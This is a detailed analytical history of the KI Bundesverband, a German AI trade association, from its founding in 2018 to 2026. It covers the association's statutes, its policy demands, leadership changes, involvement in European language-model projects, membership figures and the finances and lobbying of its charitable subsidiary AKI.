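# The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association): founding, growth and leadership, 2018 to 2026

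## The founding of the association in 2018

The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) is a Berlin-based trade association of companies in Germany that build or use artificial intelligence, or *Künstliche Intelligenz* (KI) in German. Its current legal name is Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V. The public register of interest groups kept by the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, lists it as a business association (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The association started in March 2018 and had about 50 or 60 members in its first year. In June 2026 it reported more than 650 (KI Bundesverband, 2026).

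"E.V." stands for *eingetragener Verein*, a registered association, which has members but no owners. The members' meeting elects the board, votes on the budget and changes the association's statutes. The board legally represents the association and carries out the members' decisions. Many associations also employ a managing director, who runs the office and the staff but holds no elected post. The KI Bundesverband's board members are entrepreneurs who serve unpaid. Daniel Abbou, managing director since May 2020, handles political communication, the press and support for funded projects, according to *Portrait of Daniel Abbou*, a profile published by the camera manufacturer IDS.

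### German AI companies in spring 2018

How many AI start-ups Germany had in 2018 depends on the definition. Henry Goecke and Christopher Thiele, economists at the Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft in Cologne, merged two lists from 2017 and 2018 and counted 164 companies, nearly 70 of them in and around Berlin. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) passed this figure on to members of parliament in *Informationen zu Startups im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). The economic research institute ZEW (2022) used a much broader definition and found more than 6,600 companies founded since 1995 with business models closely tied to AI. In Bitkom's *Startups* (2018), a survey of more than 300 start-ups of all kinds, four in ten already used AI. Many young companies therefore worked with AI in some way, but only a small group appeared on specialist lists of AI start-ups.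 The new association set out to organise companies of the kind on those lists.

When the association was founded in mid-March 2018, the federal government was still writing its first national AI strategy, so the association had eight months to lobby before the strategy was adopted. Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a think-tank paper published in May, that China, France and Japan had already announced large funding programmes. The Chancellor invited experts to a hearing on 29 May. On 18 July the government published key points for the strategy and promised the full text by the end of November (Bundesregierung, 2018). It adopted the strategy on 15 November, according to de.digital's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

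The KI Bundesverband was not the only association representing companies on AI. Bitkom, the large association of the German digital industry, responded to the government's key points for an AI strategy within ten weeks, and its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) welcomed them as setting the right priorities. The Bundesverband Deutsche Startups, or Startup-Verband, represented start-ups and had an AI unit by February 2019 at the latest. According to a description that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste copied from the association's website, the unit represented companies that develop or already use AI, which is very close to what the KI Bundesverband was set up to do.

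The founders gave their reasons for creating a separate body in the foreword to the KI Bundesverband's first position paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), though they did not mention either of the older associations. They described German AI founders as start-ups and small companies trying to enter a market, and said they represented "those who still want to become part of the market economy". They wanted to improve conditions for their members, help the rest of German business become competitive in AI, and take part in the debate on AI ethics.

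In the paper, the members also complained that German industry often turned to large foreign suppliers because it did not notice the AI engineering companies at home. They wrote that anyone in Germany who thought of AI thought first of IBM's Watson, which they attributed to IBM's marketing budget rather than its competence. Bitkom was an awkward place to press that complaint because its members included large IT corporations. This is an inference, but the KI Bundesverband's admission rule, which favoured companies with AI at their core, supports it.

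### The founders and the first board

The KI Bundesverband was founded on 16 March 2018, according to the first paragraph of its statutes, *Satzung des KI-Bundesverbands e.V.* The association's *Board of Directors* page describes Rasmus Rothe as a founding and board member since that date. A news report from the time, Munich Startup's *AI Federal Association presents 9-point plan*, also puts the founding in March.

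The KI Bundesverband has given two figures for its initial membership. In June 2018 its board wrote of "more than 50" member companies, but on its fourth anniversary the association said it had started in 2018 with 60 members. The figures could both be right if the 60 were counted later in the year or included individuals, who could also join. Munich Startup listed Konux, e-bot7, Alexander Thamm, Hyve and UnternehmerTUM among the early members from Munich. Philipp Müller, chief executive of the computer-vision company Signatrix, was a founding member and was elected to the board in November 2025.

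Three people signed the foreword as the board: Fabian Beringer, Jörg Bienert and Rasmus Rothe. Bienert was the chairman.

Bienert studied technical computer science and held several posts in the IT industry before founding ParStream, a big-data start-up based in Silicon Valley, which Cisco bought in 2015. He later became a partner at Alexander Thamm GmbH, a data and AI company that was already a member of the association in 2018. The conference organiser Rise of AI gives the same account of his career. Rothe, a specialist in computer vision, co-founded Merantix, a venture studio that starts companies to turn AI research into products, and became its chief technology officer. He stayed on the board throughout and became chair in November 2025, when the KI Bundesverband (2025) announced a new leadership. Beringer co-founded e-bot7 and was its chief executive, according to The Org's *Fabian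 Beringer*. He sold the company to the American firm LivePerson in 2021, according to Startbase's *e-bot7*.

Marcus Ewald chaired the advisory board, whose job was to connect the association with politics. He also co-wrote the position paper's chapters on ethics and on public datasets. Under the statutes, the board aimed to include one representative of every party in the Bundestag. According to Munich Startup, the association had five sitting members of the Bundestag among its advisers within months of its founding: Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU, Jens Zimmermann of the SPD, Manuel Höferlin of the FDP, Dieter Janecek of the Greens and Petra Sitte of the Left. They came from both government and opposition parties, but none was from the AfD, then the largest opposition party.

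### The statutes

The new association was formally a charity. Its members committed it to "exclusively and directly" charitable purposes as defined in the German tax code, and named two from the code's list: the promotion of education, including vocational training, and the general promotion of the democratic state. It was to pursue these through teaching materials, seminars and conferences, published statements, recommendations to lawmakers, and a network of contacts in business, politics and society. Members could not receive payments from the association's funds, and if it dissolved or lost its tax-privileged purposes, its assets would go to a public or charitable body for use in education.

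In Germany the tax office decides whether a body qualifies, so the clause is only the association's own claim. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the foreword of June 2018, in which the board put better conditions for member companies first among its aims. Trade associations ordinarily pursue that aim, but the statutes barred the association from primarily pursuing its own economic interests.

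Individuals and legal entities could both join. An applicant needed the written support of an existing member, and the board then decided by simple majority on three criteria:

- the applicant's core business rested primarily on AI;
- the applicant was willing and able to contribute to the association's purpose;
- the membership as a whole stayed balanced.

Taken literally, the rule on core business shut out a carmaker or an insurer that merely ran an AI department.

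The association had three organs: the members' meeting, the board and the advisory board. The three elected board members were the president, the secretary general and the treasurer. They were also responsible for the daily work, because the 2018 text does not mention a managing director. The association's members elected each of them in a separate ballot for two years, with re-election allowed. Each could represent the association alone and claim back expenses. The board also appointed the three to ten members of the advisory board and could set a fee for them.

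Every member had one vote, whatever its size. Members met once a year, or whenever a tenth of them demanded a meeting, and made most decisions by a simple majority of valid votes. Expelling a member or changing the statutes required two thirds of the vote, and changing the association's purpose or dissolving it required three quarters. Members normally voted by show of hands, but the founders also allowed votes by e-mail, cryptographic signature or blockchain.

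Members paid an annual fee, but the statutes do not specify the amount. The members' meeting set the fee and could lower or waive it for particular groups in a separate fee schedule.

### The position paper and the federal strategy

The association's first large project was the position paper, dated 25 June 2018. The association put one version online in June and another in July, with identical opening pages. More than 40 members wrote the paper as volunteers, and its 19 chapters cover subjects from schools to car manufacturing and legal services. The chapters are not always consistent. One proposes an AI hub in Berlin with 20 to 50 full-time staff, and a later one describes the same hub in almost the same words but with two full-time staff.

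The association's members thought too few German institutions produced widely cited research. Drawing on the think-tank paper by Harhoff and colleagues, they put federal funding for AI at only about €27 million a year for 2018 to 2021. They thought mathematical training in Germany was still excellent, but graduates were leaving for foreign universities and companies, and an ordinary professor's budget could not compete with what American and Chinese technology companies offered.

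Start-ups also complained that they lacked public datasets for training and testing their systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force for only a month, left them unsure what counted as personal data and when data was anonymous enough to use. The members accepted the need for data protection and mostly asked for clear guidance on what a company may do.

They were bluntest about funding. Citing figures from the market research company CB Insights, they wrote that China had attracted $7.3 billion in 2017, or 48% of the world's investment in AI start-ups, while Europe had attracted $2.1 billion, or 14%. They estimated that private funding in Europe would fall at least €10 billion short by 2022. They also wrote that an industrial company could take 18 months after a successful trial to sign a proper contract, long enough for a start-up to go out of business.

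From this the KI Bundesverband drew a nine-point plan, three points of which carried a price:

- at least €5 billion a year in additional finance for AI start-ups and small companies, from German and European programmes and from private investors;
- at least €1 billion a year for a European "moonshot" programme, modelled on DARPA, the American military research agency, to back risky projects far from the market;
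- at least €1 billion a year for joint projects between AI companies and established industry.

Under the last of these, the state would pay half the cost of a first pilot project, and half the cost of the first contract year if the customer then signed up. Only start-ups no more than five years old, with at most 50 employees and €1 million in revenue, would qualify.

The association also wanted a single research hub with at least 1,000 researchers, data studies as a compulsory school subject from the third grade, and compulsory open data pools to which both companies and public bodies would contribute. It called for test zones with lighter rules, regulations that expire unless renewed, a public information campaign, scenarios for the social effects of AI, and a German ethics council on AI.

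Some of these ideas resemble proposals in the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), but that is weak evidence that the association influenced it. According to de.digital's *Federal Government adopts Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the ministries received 109 comments in an online consultation and held six specialist forums. The association had also borrowed several of its proposals from researchers and the French strategy.

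The association and the government differed most on money. The government planned to spend about €3 billion up to 2025, which Bitkom (2018) calculated as €500 million a year and called far too little. The KI Bundesverband had asked for at least €7 billion a year. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the KI Bundesverband's figure included European and private money, while the government expected business, science and the federal states to at least double its own contribution. But even €6 billion over the whole period is less than the KI Bundesverband wanted each year, and its pilot-project scheme alone would have cost twice the annual federal figure.

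The association had wanted a central hub of 1,000 researchers, but the German Federal Government promised a network of at least twelve centres and at least 100 new professorships. It rejected a single central cluster on the ground that German expertise was spread across the country, and reported that most of those who commented in the consultation favoured a decentralised approach. The association had also wanted compulsory data pools, but the government instead offered better incentives for companies to share data voluntarily.

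The government's strategy came closest to matching the proposal for a moonshot programme. The government made AI a priority of its planned Agency for Breakthrough Innovations, which was to fund entirely new technologies and give researchers as much freedom as possible. However, the agency was national, although the government planned to cooperate with France, and the strategy did not allocate it a billion a year.

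## Jörg Bienert's presidency, 2018 to 2025

Jörg Bienert headed the KI Bundesverband for more than seven years. He signed the position paper of June 2018 as chairman, three months after the founding, and held the office until the members elected Rasmus Rothe in November 2025. In that time the association hired managing directors, opened regional groups, helped found a European umbrella body and took part in two projects to build large language models. Bienert himself campaigned mainly for public funding of such models.

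### The president and the board

Bienert worked in industry while serving as the association's unpaid president. When the KI Bundesverband (2021) presented a new board in December 2021, he was a partner at Alexander Thamm. Rise of AI also lists him as the firm's chief customer officer and as a member of an advisory board on the young digital economy at the federal economics ministry. By 2024 he was chief customer officer of Merantix Momentum, according to the Falling Walls conference profile *Joerg Bienert*. Merantix Momentum belongs to Rothe's Merantix group, so Bienert and Rothe, his longest-serving colleague, worked for related companies. The association's current rules allow each member company only one seat on the board but do not extend this limit to corporate groups.

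The KI Bundesverband's *Satzung des Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V.* (2023), the statutes of the association's legal successor, requires board members to hold a senior management post or a supervisory role at a member company. It also strengthens the president, who is now the only board member able to sign for the association alone. The vice-presidents, of whom there can be up to four, must sign in pairs. The president is also the members' public spokesman. In return, the board gave up some routine work to full-time managers, who run the office and decide who may join.

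The board changed several times around Bienert and Rothe.

| Date | On the board with Bienert | Management |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Fabian Beringer, Rasmus Rothe | none in the statutes |
| Late 2021 | Rothe, Nicole Formica-Schiller, Vanessa Just, Sven Körner | Daniel Abbou, Vanessa Cann |
| October 2023 | Rothe, Just, Robert Kilian, Cann | Abbou |
| December 2024 | Rothe, Just, Kilian, Annika von Mutius | Abbou, Stefanie Baade (deputy) |

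Beringer left the board at the members' meeting on 26 November 2021, as did Tina Klüwer, who had joined it after June 2018. Bienert and Rothe stayed, and the members elected three entrepreneurs who were already active in the association's regional groups. Formica-Schiller, founder of Pamanicor Health, was press spokeswoman for the Bavarian group and led the steering committee on EU regulation. Just, founder of the sustainability start-up juS.TECH, ran the groups for the north and north-west. Körner, managing director of thingsTHINKING, ran the Baden-Württemberg group.

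Under the 2018 statutes this board had a two-year term, and the new board members accordingly spoke of their goals for "the next two years". By October 2023 Formica-Schiller and Körner had left the board and Kilian and Cann had joined, according to the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V.* (2023). By then the successor association had taken over, and its statutes set three-year terms.

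The KI Bundesverband (2025) described the election of November 2025 as a regular one. A three-year term ending then would have started in late 2022, soon after the successor's first financial year began that September. This date is an inference, but it explains the gap better than a four-year term for the 2021 board would. Cann must have joined the board partway through the term, because she was still a managing director in November 2022. Von Mutius, co-founder of the recruitment start-up Empion, joined between October 2023 and December 2024. Under the new statutes, members fill a vacancy only for the rest of the board's term, so neither arrival would have started a new term.

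### The managing directors

Abbou, managing director since 1 May 2020, came from politics and the media. According to Rise of AI's *Daniel Abbou*, he worked early in his career as a television and radio journalist, then as press spokesman in several finance and economics ministries and as deputy government spokesman in Baden-Württemberg. He had also founded AI Hub Europe and advised politicians and companies.

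Cann was managing director at the same time as Abbou. She left to co-found nyonic, which develops language models for industry, and remained connected to the association as a board member, according to Rise of AI's *Vanessa Cann*. Table.Media's *Top of the Table 2025* lists her at the consultancy Accenture.

Baade became deputy managing director on 1 January 2024. She had managed the association's site in Baden-Württemberg and its project at Ipai, an innovation park for AI in Heilbronn. In the KI Bundesverband's *Stefanie Baade wird stv. Geschäftsführerin* (2024), Abbou linked her promotion to the aim of strengthening the association outside Berlin, particularly in Heilbronn. She still held the post in December 2024, according to the Lobbyregister's entry for the association (2024). In November 2025 Bienert and Just moved from the board into management, both as deputy managing directors.

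The association's leaders continued to do its lobbying. In December 2024 it named its five board members, along with Abbou and Baade, as the people who spoke to politicians on its behalf. It also drew on representatives of its charitable subsidiary, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz.

### Regional groups, Heilbronn and Europe

Members could join regional groups and working groups on subjects such as health, climate and regulation. The regulation group became the most elaborate. According to the KI Bundesverband's *European Policy*, a steering committee coordinated three smaller groups, each of which analysed one topic and drafted proposals. Its members included Kilian and Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf. An investment network also wrote a paper for the government that took office in late 2021, with seven recommendations on financing AI companies.

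In Baden-Württemberg the association worked with Ipai and, from September 2023, with Cyber Valley, a network for AI research around Stuttgart and Tübingen. Cyber Valley joined as an associate member under a letter of intent. Associate members can use the association's services but have no vote, so research bodies could join without reducing the companies' control. The association also worked with the Startup-Verband, although that group's AI unit covered much the same ground. With Hubraum, Deutsche Telekom's start-up incubator, the two published a study of AI start-ups and responsibility, in which 43% of German start-ups reported a clear effect of AI on their business model.

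The KI Bundesverband was a founding member of the European AI Forum, an umbrella body that had nine national AI associations by 2024. Green Transition's *Даниел Абу*, a Bulgarian conference profile, names Abbou as the forum's president. The forum gave the German association allies in Brussels and a quick source of information from other capitals. For example, before a Bundestag hearing in May 2024, an informal survey of the forum's members found that most EU countries had only begun to discuss which authorities would enforce the EU's new AI law.

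### OpenGPT-X and LEAM

Both language-model projects were responses to American systems, above all OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020. OpenGPT-X was the more secure of the two, with a fixed consortium and a federal grant. Ten German organisations from business, research and the media, led by Fraunhofer institutes, launched it in January 2022, and the economics ministry provided about €15 million. The KI Bundesverband was one of the partners. The project was also one of eleven winners in a €117 million federal competition connected with Gaia-X, a European plan for shared data infrastructure. The winners received their funding decisions on 28 February 2022.

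The OpenGPT-X consortium wanted to build a European alternative to GPT-3. In November 2024 it released Teuken-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, trained on all 24 official languages of the EU. The model covered European languages more broadly than most American models did, but it came out almost three years after the project's launch and two years after ChatGPT, when German companies could already choose among many commercial systems.

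LEAM, short for Large European AI Models, was a broader initiative that Cann helped start. She pushed for computing infrastructure reserved for AI and for more cooperation between European countries on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their own products. The association also signed a partnership with the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), which presents itself as a European counterpart to DARPA. The two agreed to work together on LEAM, and the KI Bundesverband was to join JEDI's "moonshot" committees. The association had already called for a European moonshot programme in 2018.

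LEAM had not achieved its central aim by May 2024, when Bienert told the Bundestag that Europe still lacked dedicated computing infrastructure for training large models. The initiative continued as a company, LEAM GmbH. Bienert became its managing director and leads its later model project, Soofi, according to Rise of AI's *Jörg Bienert*.

### The case for a publicly funded model

Bienert had made the argument behind both projects before either began. In August 2020 he told the newspaper Handelsblatt that a monopoly was looming in large language models and that politicians must support a comparable, openly available technology in Germany or Europe. Bienert (2024) opened *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des KI Bundesverbandes*, his evidence to the Bundestag's research committee on 15 May 2024, with this quotation and then asked what had happened in the four years since.

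He began his answer with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Private investors had put about $67 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, compared with $11 billion in the EU and Britain together and just under $1.9 billion in Germany. He argued that the American companies had used their billions to entrench their market power, while the EU had focused mainly on regulation during the same years. He estimated that negotiations over the AI Act had taken hundreds or even thousands of person-years, but gave no source.

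European start-ups could compete with the American leaders only to a limited extent, partly because they had no dedicated computing infrastructure for training large models. Companies in Germany therefore relied heavily on foreign cloud providers, which increased the risks to data protection and moved much of the profit abroad. As evidence of this reliance, Bienert cited the European Commission's finding that the EU depended on other countries for 80% of the digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property it needed.

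He concluded from this that the state had to step in. Europe had no cloud company that could finance such an effort from its own business, so he wanted the government to attract private money by acting as the first big investor and customer. He compared computing power and foundation models to motorways, as infrastructure that everyone should be able to use as open source. He also wanted a few large flagship projects instead of many small, short-lived ones, a preference the association had already shown in 2018. Bienert named no sum, although the 2018 plan had included one.

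The figures support his claim that Europe was far behind, but not his stronger claim that a monopoly was forming. They cover investment in all kinds of AI, and the Commission's 80% covers digital technology as a whole. By May 2024 several American companies were competing to sell language models. Meta had also made its Llama models available for download, and the French start-up Mistral AI, which relied mainly on private investors, had done the same with models of its own. A company could therefore already get an open model, even a European one, without a large public programme. Bienert could reply that Meta might stop publishing its models and that Mistral was small beside its American rivals. That argument, about dependence on a few suppliers, is stronger than the one about monopoly.

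The comparison with motorways also has a weakness, because a motorway lasts for decades while a language model falls behind within a year or two. A government that paid for one model would soon have to pay for the next, and Bienert did not explain who would bear that cost. The association also had an interest in this funding, since it was a partner in the kind of project he wanted the state to support.

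Bienert had even less support for his claim that a German scientist had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He hoped that its successor would "again" come from Germany. Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and only one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, was German. The example is better evidence for the 2018 complaint that German talent was leaving for American companies than for Bienert's claim that Germany already led in research.

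### Regulation and federal policy

The association wanted the EU's AI Act to provide legal certainty quickly and add as few procedures as possible. In February 2022 it urged the European Parliament to speed up work on the law. When Germany's approval came into doubt in January 2024, the KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that rejecting the law was risky, because the coming European elections could leave companies in uncertainty for months. Its main concern was that small companies would have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same product. Kilian (2024) raised this concern with the Bundestag's digital committee in *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz*, on the same day that Bienert gave evidence to the research committee. Banks, for instance, already had to validate the AI in their credit-risk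 models under the rules of BaFin, the financial regulator, so Kilian wanted BaFin to enforce the AI Act there as well. He also wanted the existing approval process for vehicles to include checks on AI in cars. He opposed a new AI authority, arguing that it would take too long to set up and might acquire too many powers. Kilian had a business interest in the subject, as he then ran CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. After the EU governments adopted the Act, Abbou said in the KI Bundesverband's *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) that its success would depend on member states applying it uniformly. The KI Bundesverband (2026) announced that the European Commission had appointed Kilian to its advisory forum on the Act in June 2026.

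The association judged federal policy mostly by whether the government funded what it had promised. In November 2022 the KI Bundesverband (2022) welcomed higher spending on AI and data infrastructure, but Bienert accused the governing coalition of slowing progress by postponing the separate digital budget promised in its coalition agreement. He also called for an AI voucher to help small and medium-sized companies invest in new technology, a proposal similar to the pilot-project subsidy of 2018 but more modest. In August 2023 the KI Bundesverband (2023) praised the research ministry's AI action plan. When the coalition collapsed in November 2024, the KI Bundesverband (2024) supported new elections and warned against a standstill in digital policy until then. That December it sent the Chancellery and the digital ministry a 14-page paper whose demands included more central coordination of AI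 policy. The next coalition agreement, in April 2025, provided for a separate digital ministry and for the state to become an anchor customer of the digital economy, a role Bienert had proposed to the Bundestag a year earlier. The KI Bundesverband (2025) welcomed both commitments and demanded quick action on them.

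## Membership, legal form and money

While its membership grew about tenfold, the KI Bundesverband replaced its original legal entity with a new one and moved nearly all its staff and project money into a charitable company it owns.

### Counting the members

The association publishes a round membership figure at the end of its press releases and reports an exact one to the lobby register. Its press releases gave around 400 AI companies in January 2024 (KI Bundesverband, 2024), more than 450 in November 2024 (KI Bundesverband, 2024) and more than 500 in April 2025 (KI Bundesverband, 2025). The original association's last entry in the register, *KI Bundesverband e.V* (Lobbyregister, 2023), lists 442 members for February 2023.

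| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 60 | KI Bundesverband |
| 2022 | almost 400 | KI Bundesverband |
| 23 February 2023 | 442 (original association) | Lobbyregister |
| 30 August 2023 | 393 (successor) | Lobbyregister, October 2023 entry |
| 31 December 2023 | 439 (399 organisations, 40 individuals) | Lobbyregister, December 2024 entry |
| 2 January 2024 | around 400 companies | KI Bundesverband |
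| 7 November 2024 | more than 450 companies | KI Bundesverband |
| 9 April 2025 | over 500 companies | KI Bundesverband |
| November 2025 | over 590 companies | KI Bundesverband |
| 31 May 2026 | 635 (569 organisations, 66 individuals) | Lobbyregister, June 2026 entry |
| 3 June 2026 | over 650 companies | KI Bundesverband |

The drop from 442 to 393 in 2023 may not mean that members left, because the two figures are for different legal entities. Some members of the original association may not yet have joined its successor by August.

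The association's membership grew fastest in percentage terms at the start. It rose from 60 to almost 400 by 2022, or roughly 50% to 60% a year, depending on the month of the later count. From the end of 2023 to May 2026 it grew by about 17% a year, and the average since March 2018 is about 33% a year. The association added around 80 members a year in both the early and recent periods. Membership barely grew between those periods, when the association was changing its legal form.

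The claim of "over 650" companies in June 2026 does not match the register. Three days earlier the association had 635 members, of which only 569 were organisations, so more than 80 organisations would have had to join in those three days. The association welcomed 15 corporate members later that month (KI Bundesverband, *Nach Satzungsreform*, 2026), but even they would have raised the number of organisations only to 584. The association may have added its subsidiary's 19 fee-paying members to all 635 of its own, though it does not say so. That gives 654, but only if individuals are counted.

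In January 2024 the press figure of around 400 still matched the number of organisations in the register, which was 399. By June 2026 the press figure had risen by more than 60%, while the number of organisations in the register had risen by 43%, so comparing press releases exaggerates the growth over that period.

### From one association to another

The successor association held its founding meeting in Berlin on 26 September 2022, according to the statutes the KI Bundesverband published in 2023. Its board amended the statutes in January and April 2023 under a clause that lets it make changes required by a court, the tax office or another authority. The successor entered the lobby register on 25 October 2023 and the original association left on 26 February 2024, so the register listed both for four months.

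The members' fees had moved to the successor earlier. The original association collected €53,600 in fees in 2021 but only €1,003 in 2022, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2022* (2023). The successor recorded €54,400 in fee income for 2022, almost the same amount as the original had in 2021. All of it was still outstanding at the end of 2022, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2024).

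The statutes and accounts contain no explanation for the change, but the two associations had different legal purposes. The original was formally a charity, and in 2022 it still held a reserve under the tax code's rules for charities. The successor exists to promote AI and its members' professional interests, and to do political work on their behalf. The aims listed in its statutes include support for members' business activities, fair conditions of competition, and the use of AI in line with European and democratic values.

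The successor may not pay profits to its members or primarily pursue its own economic interests. However, if it dissolves, the members' meeting can decide what happens to its assets, a choice the original statutes did not allow.

The successor also changed the membership rules. A company now had to devote a substantial part of its activity to developing, selling or applying AI products and data-driven business models, and was expected to have its head office in Germany. The 2018 rule was stricter, requiring a member's core business to rest primarily on AI. The original association had admitted individuals on the same terms as companies, but the successor accepted them as ordinary members only in exceptional cases and with the board's consent. Others could join as associates or as supporting members, who help finance the association, but neither group could vote. Every ordinary member still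 had one vote if it had paid its fee.

In some respects ordinary members lost influence. Under the successor's statutes, it takes a quarter of the members, rather than a tenth, to call an extra meeting. The board can expel a member by a three-quarters majority, whereas the members used to decide on expulsions. An expelled member can appeal to a standing committee, but the board sets up and supervises it. Because many members compete with one another, the new rules also bar them from using the association to exchange information on prices, margins, customers or planned investments.

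### The charitable subsidiary

The successor's statutes allow it to found or own charitable companies that promote research. It has one, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz (AKI) gGmbH. A gGmbH is a limited company with charitable status. AKI's purpose is to promote science and research through studies, events and publications. It shares an office with the association. AKI's managing directors are Valentina Kerst and Daniel Abbou, who is also a managing director of the association.

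The Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz (AKI) is older than the successor association that now owns it. Its first accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2022* (2023), begin on 13 January 2022, before the successor existed. At the end of that year the original association held a €25,000 stake, equal to AKI's entire share capital. A year later the successor held the same stake, so the stake was transferred during 2023. The successor recorded no gift that year, which suggests that it paid the full €25,000.

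Each body's later accounts still give its founding date, for example "26 September 2024", as the start of the reporting period, but the figures cover whole calendar years.

### Income and spending in 2024

The association itself is small. In 2024 it took in €108,500 in members' fees and about €8,200 from other business, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2024* (2025). The fees averaged about €247 for each member it had at the start of the year. It recorded no staff costs or rent. It spent about €10,600 on the European AI Forum and smaller sums on travel, legal advice and hospitality, and finished the year with a surplus of €59,224. The surplus equalled more than half of its fee income and raised its net assets to about €172,000.

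AKI's operating income was €1,385,413, almost thirteen times the association's fees. About €1.05 million of this, or three quarters, came from project grants, according to the Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2024* (2025). Donations brought in €190,450 and contributions from supporting companies about €119,000. The rest came mainly from events, research services and other small items. AKI spent €947,194 on staff and about €400,000 on other costs, and had a surplus of €29,033.

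All the project grants came from public funds. The Lobbyregister (2025) lists the funder of each project in 2024, and the Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2026) does the same for 2025, with amounts in ranges of €10,000.

| Project | Funder named in the register | 2024 (thousand €) | 2025 (thousand €) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control | 445 | 990–1,000 |
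| Mittelstand-Digital Zentrum Franken | Federal economics ministry | 259 | 190–200 |
| OpenGPT-X | Federal interior ministry | 188 | none listed |
| Deploy AI | European Commission | 136 | 170–180 |
| TrustLLM | European Commission | 19 | up to 10 |
| LLM Bridge | European Commission | none | 180–190 |
| Soofi | Federal economics ministry, through VDI Technologiezentrum | none | 70–80 |

AI Village is a plan for an AI innovation campus, financed from a federal programme for coal regions. AKI connects the people and organisations involved. In Franconia it does similar work for a centre that helps small and medium-sized companies with digital technology. Its part in the language-model project OpenGPT-X also consisted of networking and public relations. The register lists the interior ministry for that project, although the overall grant came from the economics ministry.

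In Soofi, the model project that Jörg Bienert leads, AKI heads the consortium and handles project management and communications. For LLM Bridge, it organises events and publishes a study on European language models. Judging by these descriptions, AKI receives its grants mostly for bringing people together and publicising projects, while its partners do the technical work.

The grants listed for 2025 total between €1.60 million and €1.66 million, at least 50% more than in 2024. About 60% of that came from the AI Village project, so AKI would have to replace a large part of its income or cut staff when the project ends.

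The donations depend even more on a single source. Die KI Stiftung Heilbronn, a charitable foundation company, gave between €180,001 and €190,000 a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025, nearly all of AKI's donations. The association has a site in Heilbronn.

AKI's supporting companies are far larger than the typical start-up in the association. Its main contributors in 2025 were REWE Digital, the technology arm of a supermarket group, the logistics company Kühne & Nagel and the farm machinery maker Claas. AKI received between €150,001 and €160,000 from its supporters that year, or about €8,000 each if it had the 19 supporters it reported in May 2026. The association's several hundred members together paid only slightly more, between €180,001 and €190,000. Large companies were already helping to finance the group before the association created a membership category for them in 2026.

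The association's fee income rose by at least 66% between 2024 and 2025, roughly twice as fast as the membership reported in its press releases, so the average member must have paid more than before.

### The growth of the staff

AKI's staff costs rose from €260,141 in 2022 to €679,672 in 2023, according to the Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2024), and to €947,194 in 2024. They more than tripled in two years partly because employees moved between entities. The original association spent about €201,700 on its own staff in 2022, while its successor spent nothing on staff in 2024. Across the whole group, staff costs roughly doubled, from about €462,000 to €947,000.

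The expansion did not always cover its costs. AKI first reported a loss of €20,820 for 2023, then restated it as €63,530 after adding €42,710 in income tax. It recorded another €33,686 in income tax for 2024. Even charitable companies can owe tax on commercial activities.

### Spending on lobbying

The original association reported lobbying costs of €10,001 to €20,000 for 2022. Its successor reported none for the last months of 2022, at most €10,000 for 2023, and €70,001 to €80,000 for 2025.

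The association's own figures leave out much of the lobbying, because AKI's staff also lobby. For 2023 AKI reported lobbying costs of €80,001 to €90,000 and the equivalent of 2.2 full-time posts, according to the Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2025). The association reported 0.75 of a post for the same year, although its accounts show almost no staff costs. For 2025 each body reported €70,001 to €80,000 and one full-time post. If these are separate costs, the group spent between €140,000 and €160,000 on lobbying that year, but the two bodies may have reported the same work twice.

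AKI's entry describes its lobbying for the association as a formal assignment. According to the May 2025 version, AKI "mainly" carries out the association's lobbying, but versions since July 2025 use "additionally" instead. AKI received €0 from the association for this work in each year from 2023 to 2025.

### What the division permits

The two-part structure lets the association openly pursue its members' commercial interests while its subsidiary keeps the benefits of charitable status. AKI can accept tax-deductible donations, take part in publicly funded research projects and employ a staff that members' fees could not fund. If a project fails, the association's direct financial risk is largely limited to its €25,000 stake. The association can also accurately report that it is funded mainly by members' fees and received no public grant above €10,000 in 2025. Its register entry names AKI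 as its subsidiary, but the €1.6 million in grants is listed only in AKI's separate entry.

The free lobbying is the hardest part of the arrangement to justify. German law generally bars a charitable company from using its funds to benefit its shareholders, and AKI's only shareholder is a trade association that could afford to pay. AKI can argue that it shares the association's aims and also lobbies on its own behalf. But the legislative projects in its entry include easier public procurement for start-ups and a new European company form, which are only loosely connected to science and research. The tax office would have to decide whether such work fits AKI's charitable purpose.

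The accounts do not show that project grants paid for lobbying. In 2023 AKI had about €371,000 in donations and supporters' contributions, several times its reported lobbying costs. But the grants help sustain an organisation whose staff lobby the government, including some of the ministries that provide the grants. In December 2024, for instance, the association sent its demands on AI policy to the economics ministry, which was financing AKI's work in Franconia that year.

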